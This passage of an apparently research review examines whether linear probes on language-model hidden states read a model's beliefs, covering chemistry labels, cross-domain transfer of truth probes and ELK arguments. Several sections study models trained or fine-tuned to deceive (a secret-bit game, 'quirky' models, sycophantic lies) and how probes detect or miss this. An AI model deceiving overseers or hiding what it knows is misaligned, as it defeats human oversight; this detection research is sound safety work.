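The prompt's instruction to reason step by step supports this explanation. A model could list ethanol's atoms, recall a contribution for each and add them up, as in the table above. The total needn't exist in any hidden state until late in that process. However, the prompted test used 200 molecules that had passed a cut-off for size and complexity, while the probes used a different set of 1,000. The probes also fitted 2,560 weights to at most 1,000 examples, so they may have missed information that was there. Probing the hidden states at successive points in the written reasoning, on the same 200 molecules, would show when each answer appears.

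Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *LATENT-JEPA* with a chemistry model that takes up to six reasoning steps as hidden vectors before it writes anything. They fitted a linear probe at each step to predict an embedding (a numerical summary) of the molecule in the correct solution. A new training method raised the similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings at the last step from 0.186 to 0.397, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With this method, the similarity generally increased from step to step. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method had trained the final hidden vector to predict the same kind of embedding. The probe's target was also the correct molecule, which may differ from the one the model was about to propose.

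A computed label can also mark a correct belief as wrong. Raja and colleagues asked for a molecule's logP without naming a method and scored the answer against RDKit's formula. A model that reproduced ethanol's measured value, −0.31, would have been wrong according to the label. Rank correlation reduces the effect of such differences because it depends only on the order of the molecules.

When Karnysheva and colleagues prompted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for measured values, its typical error was 2.53 on lipophilicity and 8.96 on solubility, far worse than guessing the average. This measure squares each error, so a few wild answers can raise it a lot, and the model may have ranked the molecules better than these figures suggest.

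Chemistry also offers a check that needs no labels. A molecule's weight and toxicity don't depend on the notation used to write it, so a model's beliefs about them shouldn't either. Qwen3-4B did poorly on this check, with a rank correlation for its logP answers that ranged from 0.37 with DeepSMILES, a SMILES variant that marks branches and rings differently, to 0.74 with InChI, another standard notation. In MolFormer, Kenneth and colleagues found that rewriting a molecule as a valid but non-canonical string disturbed the model's sparse features more than corrupting the string did. Many of the affected features in the early layers track a symbol's position, which changes when the string starts from a different atom. A probe fitted only to canonical strings could therefore give a different answer for the same molecule.

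### The comparisons still missing

None of these studies fitted probes to quantum-chemical energies, although suitable labels exist. Karnysheva and colleagues used only the molecular structures from PCQM4Mv2, a dataset that also gives each molecule's computed energy gap, roughly the energy needed to lift an electron to the next available level. QM9, another standard dataset, has more than a dozen computed properties for about 134,000 small molecules.

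The energy gap would be a better target than total energy because it depends less on a molecule's size. About 99% of ethanol's total energy is the sum of the energies of its separate atoms, so a probe that counted atoms would seem to predict total energies almost perfectly.

The studies also don't compare exact, approximate and measured labels using the same probe on the same molecules. LogP would suit such a test, because many molecules have both a calculated and a measured value. A researcher could fit a probe to calculated values only, then test it on held-out molecules for which the formula is wrong. The formula is about 0.3 too high for ethanol and almost 0.5 too low for hexanol, whose measured logP is about 2.0. If the probe's predictions consistently differed from the formula in the direction of the measured values, the model would probably represent something closer to the real property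 than the formula does, because the probe could not have learned this pattern from its labels.

Such a test would need many molecules. Wildman and Crippen's formula leaves about 8% of the variation in measured logP unexplained, while Elabid and colleagues' linear probe leaves about 20% of the variation in calculated logP unexplained. For any one molecule, the probe's error would usually hide the difference between the calculated and measured values. Averaging over thousands of molecules could still reveal a consistent lean toward one or the other. The lipophilicity dataset that Karnysheva and colleagues used is large enough, but it records logD, which differs slightly from logP because it also counts the electrically charged forms of a molecule. The test would have to leave out molecules that carry a charge in water, or correct for the charge.

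## Testing whether a probe checked in one domain works in another

Most of the probes described so far are meaningful only in the domain they were fitted in. A probe for the direction a robot faces would still return a direction if given a model's hidden state for a molecule, but the answer would be nonsense. The probes that can be used across domains predict something that exists in all of them, such as whether a statement is true (a truth probe) or whether the model's own answer is right (a correctness probe).

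Even for these probes, transfer can mean three things:

- **The fitted probe transfers** if the same weights give accurate readings in the new domain. Only this kind of transfer requires no answers from the new domain.
- **The recipe transfers** if the same layer, size of probe and kind of training data work again after refitting on answers from the new domain.
- **The general finding transfers** if models represent such states in the new domain too, perhaps at another layer or in another form.

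A method for fitting probes can work in a new domain even if a probe fitted in another domain does not. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), correctness probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on another benchmark, HaluEval. Refitting on HaluEval raised the AUROC to 0.99. A researcher without the answers to HaluEval could not have refitted the probes, and would not have known that the original ones did worse than chance on it.

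### From easy, truthful answers to hard, false ones

The quirky models answer truthfully when Alice is in the prompt and wrongly when Bob is, which tests whether a fitted probe still works when the model's answers become false. Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, five of them arithmetic, and fine-tuned eight base models separately on each set. The questions in one set are about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. With Bob in the prompt, the model learned to answer yes if the city is east of Greenwich.

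In the hardest test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt and scored them on the hardest quarter with Bob. An overseer who can check only easy answers would be in a similar position. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, which averaged 0.53, is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's wrong answers. The ceiling, which averaged 0.87, is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The best method reached 0.79, which closes the 75% of the gap mentioned earlier. It runs the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and fits a linear probe to the two hidden states together.

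Results varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres, 88% on multiplication and 81% on addition, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on school science. On two sets, the figure was negative and meaningless because the floor and ceiling were almost equal. For state and provincial capitals they were 0.89 and 0.93, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would have scored −100%.

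Each probe was also fitted and scored on the same set of questions. The results are therefore evidence that probes transfer from easy to hard questions and from truthful to untruthful contexts, but they don't show that a probe fitted on addition works on geography.

When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe using the correct answers to Bob's questions, it recovered 98% of the gap, so the hidden states contained nearly all the information, some of which the transferred probes missed. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. These are the same when Alice is in the prompt, so a probe that tracks either one fits the training data equally well.

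In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that isolates this ambiguity. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

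The true bit and the required answer always match for allies and always differ for rivals, so a probe that scores an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rivals scores 0.994 for the required answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. In the deceptive models whose layers Jayabahu compares, the ally-fitted probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, which agrees with Mallen and colleagues' finding about middle layers.

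A probe that scores perfectly in one setting can do badly in another. Jayabahu fitted two probes to Llama-3.1-8B using differently worded prompts. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly under one of those prompts, but on rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Fitting the probe on both kinds of conversation solves the problem only if the researcher already has labelled examples of the model deceiving someone. The game is also very simple. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

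### Correctness probes moved between subjects

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that often reach several intermediate answers in a long chain of reasoning. They fitted small probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct, then applied them unchanged to other benchmarks. The table shows the probes' AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

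| Probe fitted on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with little loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer from logic to mathematics is unstable, although the logic probe still ranked mathematical answers fairly well. Its probabilities were much worse than its rankings. Its calibration error (the average difference between a probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are right) was 0.17 to 0.31 on mathematics, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for probes fitted on the same mathematics benchmark. Calibration could also be poor when a probe was transferred within mathematics, and the MATH probe's error on AIME was 0.28.

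*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe's rankings transferred better than its probabilities. A probe fitted on trivia questions from TriviaQA still ranked answers to mathematics problems well. But the model had answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly and 94% of the mathematics problems, so the probe's probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right. A transferred probe may therefore show which of two answers is more likely to be right without showing whether either is likely enough to rely on.

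A correctness probe may also succeed by detecting how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states. In mathematics, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own, and on one benchmark they mostly worked better. On factual questions, the model's own states worked better. So a correctness probe that works across mathematics benchmarks may be detecting difficulty, which is weak evidence of what this particular model believes.

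Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, came to a similar conclusion about code. Their predictors of program correctness transferred between benchmarks mainly by detecting problems that the model tends to fail. The predictors had little ability to rank several attempts at the same problem, where difficulty is the same for every attempt. The transfer between coding benchmarks that Silva and colleagues reported could have the same explanation.

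Fitted correctness probes often fail to transfer between less similar subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared seven datasets and found that probes transferred among sets of general factual questions, but mostly not between these and mathematics or biology. Training on all the other datasets together did not solve the problem.

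The word "orthogonal" in their title is too strong. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but that threshold is far above the similarity of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in a hidden state of 3,584 numbers. Ordinary cosine similarity also gives equal weight to directions along which hidden states barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a version that gives those directions less weight. It predicted how well truth probes would transfer better than the ordinary version did (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56).

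Ying and colleagues also found that one probe could work across all their domains if its training data included every domain. This is consistent with the results of Azizian and colleagues, who left the target dataset out of the training data. A common direction may exist, but a researcher may need answers from the new domain to find it.

### Validity or plausibility

A truth probe can also succeed by detecting which statements sound right. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested for this with logic problems. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one edit that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

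A linear probe on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.964. The problems had 30 logical structures, each written in 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data, and they chose the layer using only the training structures.

Most of the invalid conclusions were negated versions of valid ones, and a negated sentence may look odd whatever the premises are. The researchers therefore measured how much a probe could tell without the right premises:

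| What the model read before the conclusion | All conclusions | Role swaps only |
|---|---|---|
| The correct premises | 0.962 | 0.915 |
| Premises from another problem | 0.828 | not given |
| No premises | 0.817 | 0.592 |

A probe can get much of the overall score from the conclusion alone. For negated conclusions, a probe reached 0.933 without any premises. Role swaps are a fairer test because they keep the same words and exchange who does what. For example, "the editor thanked the author" becomes "the author thanked the editor", which is about equally plausible. The premises made a large difference on this test, but there were only 46 role swaps, so the figures are rough.

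Mazes remove plausibility as a cue to whether a claim is true. The model reads a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up, followed by a claim about where an ant ends up. To make the false claims, Villuri and colleagues shuffled the true endpoints among paths with the same number of moves, so every false endpoint was the true endpoint of another path. The coordinates alone therefore don't indicate whether a claim is true, and a probe given only the claim scored exactly 0.500.

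The model again answered YES to everything. The probe reached 0.704 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 on paths of four to six moves. The model seems to have partly worked out the short paths and almost none of the long ones. But a probe might also do fairly well on short paths by detecting only whether the claimed endpoint lies in roughly the right direction. False endpoints in the same direction as the true one would test whether the model had calculated the position.

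In the logic test, most of the information had also reached the model's output. The difference between its scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but YES always scored higher. Raising the threshold for answering YES to a value fitted on other structures increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. This bias toward YES is the same kind of bias as in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-class example.

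Villuri and colleagues fitted new probes for the mazes, so they tested their recipe rather than the logic probe itself. The recipe's choice of layer carried over well, since layer 18 was best in both tasks. They also say a probe from the Qwen model detected validity in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 with an AUROC of 0.990. But the two models' hidden states have different lengths (1,024 and 3,072 numbers), so the same weights can't have been applied to both, and this probe was presumably refitted too. Applying the logic probe to the mazes would be an easy next test, since the same model answers YES or NO in both tasks.

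### From arithmetic and logic to facts and forecasts

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether probes transfer from a computable domain to factual questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, they fitted truth probes to Llama-3.1-8B on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", half of them false. They then tested the probes on statements about which country a city is in, including negated statements and statements about two cities.

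A probe fitted on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements, but one fitted on two-step equations transferred poorly. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the AUROCs rose to 1.00 and 0.96, respectively.

The number of steps mattered more than the subject. The one-step probe did much worse on two- and three-step equations than on cities. Probes also failed when a statement required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. In one case, a probe fitted on statements about two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe fitted on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the transferred probe missed information that was present.

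The probes may score higher with an instruction because they detect the answer the model is about to give, rather than whether the statement is true. If the prompt asks whether a statement is correct, the last hidden state comes just before the model's answer. Llama would get facts such as the location of Paris right, so its answers would almost always match the truth. Jayabahu's game has the same ambiguity, and Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the model's answers. This explanation is less likely for the score of 0.96 without an instruction.

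Ying and colleagues also found that probes fitted on logical statements worked well on empirical ones, and on statements about definitions, fiction and ethics. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of these statements except the ones about ethics, and a probe could have picked up some habit in how Gemini writes false statements. The probes mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

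Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite direction in *No Answer Needed*. They fitted correctness probes on trivia questions, using the hidden state before the model began its answer. The probes transferred to other factual questions and to simple sums, but they were close to chance on GSM8K's word problems. A trivia probe transferred better to mathematics in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, perhaps because the probe scored the model's completed reasoning. Before a model starts on a word problem, its hidden state may contain little information about whether its answer will be right.

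*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) trained detectors on reasoning benchmarks and tested them on factual completion and fact-checking. A detector that combined hidden states from several layers with the changes between layers did better than a simple linear probe. But the training benchmarks included school science and common-sense questions, so this isn't a clean test of transfer from computed answers to facts.

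How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes among three datasets without refitting them. For a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common answer. For Gemma and Qwen models, they did worse than that guess on average. Successful transfer in one model is weak evidence that probes will transfer in another.

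The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the studies described here fitted a probe on code or mathematics and scored it on forecasts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes on three language models gave better-calibrated forecasts than the models themselves, but they fitted those probes on forecasting questions.

### Withholding the simulator

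In most of these tests, the researchers had the second domain's answers while they were still choosing how to set up the probe. Ying and colleagues chose the layer, probe type and token-averaging method by comparing scores across domains. Poulis and colleagues examined every layer on every task before reporting their main transfer results at layer 25. Researchers could not make these choices the same way for a question with no known answer.

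The choice of layer can determine whether a probe works in another domain. At layers 4 to 10, Poulis and colleagues' probe for simple city statements was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. A researcher who chose the earliest layer that worked on the simple statements would have picked a probe that failed on the negated ones.

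A stricter design treats a second computable domain as if it had no simulator:

1. The researcher picks two domains and writes the same kind of question for both, such as true-or-false statements about what a program prints and about where a planet will be.
2. Using only the first domain, the researcher settles the prompt, layer, token position, type of probe, training data, threshold and scoring rule.
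3. The researcher applies the probe to the second domain and publishes a prediction for every question before running the simulator.
4. The researcher runs the simulator and scores the predictions once.

The published plan should also include baselines, especially the model's own answer, its scores for each possible answer, and a probe given only the claim. The second domain should contain questions on which the plausible answer is wrong, such as a program in which a variable called "total" does not hold a total. If the probe fails and the researcher tries another layer, the second attempt has to use a third domain, because the second domain's answers are no longer secret.

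A variant can test the recipe for fitting a probe. The researcher refits the probe in the second domain, using only questions that a person could check by hand, and then uses the simulator to grade the probe on harder ones. Mallen and colleagues' easy-to-hard test resembles this. They compare it to "sandwiching", in which researchers try to get good answers from a model using only weak supervision, and stronger experts then grade the results.

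Tests of AI agents already use a similar procedure. In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), some tasks score an agent's frozen predictions against outcomes it never saw, with a measure fixed before the run. Several of the probe studies meet part of the standard:

| Study | What the researchers settled without the target's answers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Layer and direction, from trivia alone | The probe goes from facts to arithmetic, not the other way |
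| Campos and colleagues | Layer, from the first benchmark or programming language | Both domains are code |
| Villuri and colleagues | Layer and probe, from other logical structures | New probes for the mazes |
| Mallen and colleagues | Layer, by a rule applied only to the training questions | Same subject, and results on the test contexts inspired the rule |
| Poulis and colleagues | Probe weights, from arithmetic alone | They had seen results for every layer |

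Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues come closest to this kind of test. They set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer and kept the other datasets for the final test. Starting with arithmetic or code instead would take little extra work, because the datasets and methods already exist. Internò and colleagues' tests on new physical parameters could be made stricter in the same way, if the second system involved a different kind of physics and researchers did not look at its simulation until the end.

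Researchers wouldn't need to hide the answers to forecasting questions, because nobody would know them yet. A researcher could fit a probe on statements about programs, publish its probabilities for a few hundred events due in the next three months, and then compare their accuracy with that of the model's own forecasts once the outcomes are known.

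## What success in computable domains supports about questions nobody can simulate

Forecasts due within a few months can eventually be scored, but the answers to many other questions never arrive, or arrive too late to be useful. A researcher who applies a probe to such a question has to argue from the domains where a simulator could check it. The argument has four premises:

1. In a computable domain, the method gives correct answers on cases outside its training data.
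2. It does so by reading what the model represents as true, not by working out the answer itself or by detecting something that merely accompanies truth.
3. The model represents its answers to open questions in a form that the same method can read.
4. The open question has a definite answer, which the model and the researchers would describe in the same terms.

If all four are true, the method reports what the model believes about the open question. Whether that belief is correct depends on how good the model is at questions of that kind.

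Nobody has answers to the questions we can't simulate, so we can't refit a probe on them. The method has to be a probe fitted elsewhere or a procedure that works without labels. Experiments on programs, orbits and molecules support the first premise well in many cases. The other three premises are harder to establish.

### Probes as calibrated instruments

Scientists often trust an instrument on unknown cases because it worked on known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, a device that separates light into its wavelengths. Before using it on an unfamiliar substance, physicists can check whether it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known set of wavelengths in the light from hydrogen. If it does, they have more reason to believe its other readings. Allan Franklin, who co-wrote the entry, counts this kind of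 check, called calibration, among several strategies that justify belief in a result without guaranteeing that the result is correct.

Internò and colleagues treat a probe as a measuring instrument and conclude that its weights must stay fixed. They also tested a probe whose weights could change over time. In the turbulent gas layer, its error was 22.1%, compared with 36.9% for the fixed probe. They still preferred the fixed probe because one that adjusts to each moment may itself be approximating the physics.

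The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that calibration can settle a dispute. He describes a circle, the experimenters' regress, in which scientists judge an instrument good because it produces good results, and judge the results good because they come from a good instrument (summarised in Perovic 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*). Calibration seems to break this circle by testing the instrument on a known signal that stands in for the unknown one, but a critic can always argue that the two signals differ.

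Collins's main example is the early search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars, while six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and were able to recover the pulses, but Weber's method of analysis could not recover them. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim longer by rejecting this test, since it is debatable whether an electrical push on a bar mimics a gravitational wave.

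Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this case is unusual. In most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and where its adequacy is unclear, physicists put considerable effort into demonstrating it. Weber's critics also had evidence besides the pulses. When Weber suggested that real waves might produce longer signals, which would suit his method better, they ran that method on their own data and searched for long signals, and still found nothing.

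Collins says that Franklin misreads him and that he never claimed the critics behaved irrationally. He still holds that calibration alone need not end an argument, which is compatible with most of what Franklin says.

Probes seem more like the gravitational-wave detectors than the spectrometer. Physicists know that light of a given wavelength behaves the same way whatever substance emitted it, so hydrogen is a good surrogate for everything else. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a network represents truth, and they have seen probes fitted on one subject fail on another that looks fairly similar. Franklin's reply therefore describes work that researchers still have to do.

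Independent confirmation could do part of that work. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists can trust a pattern of dots in a cell when several kinds of microscope show it, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if instruments with such different faults produced the same false pattern. Suppose two methods each report a model's yes-or-no belief correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right in 94% of cases. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing, and two probes fitted to the same labels may well make the same errors. Mallen and colleagues make the related point that a method no more accurate than existing sources is still useful if its errors are unrelated to theirs.

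The history of physics also suggests a danger in adjusting a probe on questions without known answers. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when their result matched the value of 1 that their theory predicted. Repeated measurements later converged on a different value. Similarly, a researcher who tries probes at several layers on an open question, and stops when the readings look sensible, would be selecting the probe that matches the researcher's own expectations.

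### What a probe learns from computed labels

Training on computed labels rewards a probe for matching the correct answer, which matches the model's belief only when the model is right. In the addition study by Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, anyone who chose between probes by how well they matched the correct sums would have discarded one that accurately decoded the model's answers.

The best remedy is to fit the probe on questions the model can answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on such questions, and compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with monetary policy, and assumes the speaker is mostly right about them. Once the method works on easy questions, it can be used to look for false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with implanted falsehoods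 are encouraging because probes fitted on ordinary facts mostly followed the model's new belief instead of the truth.

Ruling out reporters that don't report what the model represents is harder. Correct human labels can't distinguish Christiano and colleagues' direct translator, which reports what the model represents, from their human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. Labels computed by simulation can penalise a reporter for copying human mistakes, but not for predicting the simulation's output, because those predictions always match the labels.

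A probe for where a thrown ball will land could read the landing point that the model expects, or it could read the ball's speed and angle and apply the textbook formula. If the model's expectations are correct, the two methods agree on every simulated throw. They may disagree in a strong wind, which the formula ignores. Nobody knows what the second method would report on a question that has no formula.

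Christiano and colleagues describe how the same problem returns as labels improve. If experts with AI assistants supply the labels, a reporter can no longer pass training by copying an ordinary observer. But it could still pass by making the best inference possible from everything that people understand. Such a reporter would fail only when the AI relied on something outside human understanding, such as an unknown physical effect in transistors that lets the AI corrupt a computer's memory.

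One response is to limit what the probe can compute. A linear probe cannot execute a loop hundreds of times, so if it reads the result correctly, the model must have done most of the computation. Christiano and colleagues considered similar limits on reporters and found that they don't always favour the direct translator. If the AI represents a room as a collection of atoms, translating that into the number of people present could be more complicated than imitating a human observer.

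Limits on computation are also less useful if the model has already computed the conventional answer. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it is likely to represent what a textbook, an expert or a standard program would say. A linear probe could read that representation as easily as the model's own belief.

A more direct test uses pairs of cases. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two situations that look identical on camera, but in one a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can give different answers. For a physics simulator, the equivalent pair is two inputs that differ only in something the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator without air resistance gives equal falling times for a feather and a steel pellet of the same mass.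 If the model expects the feather to fall more slowly, a probe that reads the model's expectation should show a difference, and one that predicts the simulator's output should not.

Such pairs are available only where someone knows what the simulator omits. They can expose a bad probe in a computable domain, but on an open question perhaps nobody knows which differences matter.

The conventional answer is easier to find if the model learned from the same simulator or formula that supplies the labels. A probe could then succeed by detecting what the usual program would output. Text about open questions contains opinions instead of program output, so on those questions the same probe might detect the prevailing opinion.

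Newly generated cases remove part of this problem, since the training text can't contain the result of a random program written after training. But a model can still learn a formula and apply it to new cases. To detect that, researchers need measurements that differ from the formula's predictions, such as laboratory values of logP for molecules where the formula is known to be inaccurate.

### Questions without an agreed state

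Researchers can list what there is to know about a computable domain. The robot has a direction and a position, a program has variables, and a planet has a mass and a velocity. A researcher can therefore name the target before fitting the probe and get its value from the simulator.

Many open questions have no precise, agreed meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Economists disagree about what the theory includes and how much of it would have to be right. A probe would still return a number for the sentence "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", but that number might not correspond to any one claim that the model represents as true or false.

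Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable model might not use human concepts at all. They imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology without representing the beliefs or preferences of individual people. The information needed to answer a question about one person might be spread across these principles, and fitting a probe on programs would not train it to combine that information correctly.

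Even in fluid dynamics, where the equations are known, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found that features of the model Walrus kept similar roles only intermittently and did not match the standard ways of breaking down a flow. They warn that researchers may be projecting their own expectations onto these features. Researchers can sometimes find the right terms, as they did in Othello, where labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" worked after "black" and "white" had failed. But they recognised the better terms because they could score both sets against the true board.

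The best answer to this worry is to ask narrower questions. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to cases where an answer would be unambiguously wrong, such as saying that the diamond is in the room after someone has removed it. Organizers of forecasting contests similarly write down in advance what will count as a yes. "Will this country's economy shrink for two quarters in a row?" has a much clearer answer than "Will there be a crisis?" Narrowing questions in this way makes the fourth premise reasonable for many practical questions, but it excludes some of the most interesting ones.

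### The difficulty of showing that two domains are alike

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity corresponds to the third premise. If a model represents truth in the same way across subjects, a probe fitted on one subject can read beliefs about another. They see weak evidence against uniformity in a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. They add that uniformity can take more complicated forms, such as a rule that predicts the right layer for each kind of sentence, since probes for compound sentences worked better at later layers.

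Any attempt to show that the model treats open questions in the same way faces a problem that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes it for economic policy. Suppose an experiment shows that smaller classes improve students' results in one region, and officials want to know whether they would in another. The officials need evidence that the regions are alike in relevant ways. If that evidence has to include how class size affects results in the second region, they already have their answer and don't need the experiment.

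Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ, and probes can encounter all of them:

| Level of difference | In schools | In a probed model |
|---|---|---|
| How common each condition is | One region has better teachers | Forecasts are longer and less certain than statements about programs |
| How strongly one thing affects another | Good teachers make more difference in one region | The same direction separates true from false, but with a different threshold |
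| Which causes exist at all | Smaller classes have no effect in one region | The model has no representation of truth for forecasts |

Generally, only the first of the three kinds of difference can be measured without knowing any answers. For example, the researchers who applied a probe trained on trivia to mathematics problems needed the answers to find that its probabilities were off.

Khosrowi discusses a partial solution from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who proposed comparing two mechanisms only at the late stages that every effect must pass through, rather than in full. Khosrowi argues that this rarely helps when nobody has yet tried the policy in the new place. Researchers who study a model are in a better position because they can give it open questions whenever they like and edit its hidden states while it answers.

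Every answer passes through the late stages of a language model, but those stages are also where a probe is most likely to detect what the model is about to say instead of what it believes. Researchers could make a better comparison by finding an earlier representation that affects several kinds of behaviour, such as the model's stated answer, its plans and the bets it recommends. If editing that representation has similar effects for computed and open questions, the third premise becomes more plausible.

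Mallen and colleagues also tested a warning system that doesn't require answers to the hard questions. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer while the model answered easy questions truthfully, then measured how unusual the outputs were on hard ones. This measure distinguished untruthful contexts from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95. A similar check could flag open questions that the model processes in an unfamiliar way. However, the easy and hard questions in those experiments shared a subject, and a detector fitted on programs might flag a forecast simply because it is a forecast.

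### A limit on error that includes an unknown term

Learning theory gives an exact version of the problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study classifiers trained in one domain, called the source, and used in another, called the target. Their everyday example is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and given to a new user. For a probe, the source could be statements about programs and the target could be forecasts. Leaving out a correction for limited sample size, their result is

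target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + *λ*

Each error is the share of yes-or-no cases that the probe gets wrong. Two probes of the permitted kind may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence *d* is twice the largest such difference in rates for any pair. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single probe could achieve.

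The proof follows from comparing the fitted probe with the best joint probe, the one that achieves *λ*:

1. If the fitted probe is wrong on a target case, either the best joint probe is wrong too or the two probes disagree. The target error is therefore at most the best joint probe's target error plus the rate of disagreement in the target.
2. By the definition of *d*, the rate of disagreement in the target is at most the rate in the source plus ½*d*.
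3. Two probes can disagree on a source case only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these together gives the formula, because the best joint probe's source and target errors add up to *λ*.

A researcher can measure the source error with a simulator and estimate the divergence from unlabelled questions. But calculating *λ* requires the target's answers, because it includes an error rate on the target. Suppose a probe is wrong on 2% of statements about programs and ½*d* is 0.05. If the best joint probe would be wrong on 1% of the statements and 4% of the forecasts, *λ* is 0.05 and the fitted probe's error on forecasts is at most 12%. If the best joint probe would instead be wrong on 45% of the forecasts, the researcher could have exactly the same data, but *λ* would be 0.46 and the limit would be 53%, which is no better than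 guessing.

Ying and colleagues found that one probe could work across all their domains, which suggests that *λ* was small for those domains. They could learn this only because they had answers from every domain. Each pair of computable domains allows a similar check, but none of the results measures *λ* for a question without a known answer.

In practice, the divergence would usually be too large for the limit to be useful. Hidden states contain a lot of information about a sentence's subject, so some linear probe can probably distinguish forecasts from statements about programs. If that probe answers yes to 99% of the forecasts and 1% of the statements, it disagrees with a probe that always answers no at those same rates. Then ½*d* is at least the difference between those rates, 0.98, and the formula guarantees almost nothing.

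The correction for sample size is also large. For linear probes on hidden states of 4,096 numbers, with a million unlabelled cases from each domain and 95% confidence, it adds about 1.4 to an error rate that can't exceed 1.

Transfer may still succeed, because the formula only sets an upper limit on the error, and actual errors may be far lower. Equations and statements about cities must be easy to tell apart, yet Poulis and colleagues' probe transferred well from one to the other. The theory shows that such success depends on a fact about the model that can't be learned from the source answers or the unlabelled questions.

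Adjusting the probe to the unlabelled questions isn't dependable either. A common adjustment gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target, but a separate paper led by Ben-David (2010) found that in some cases this greatly increased the error. Ben-David and colleagues do show that a small number of labelled target examples can help when combined with many from the source. For forecasts, the labelled target examples could be questions that have already been settled, provided the model did not see the outcomes in training.

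### How much confidence a success should add

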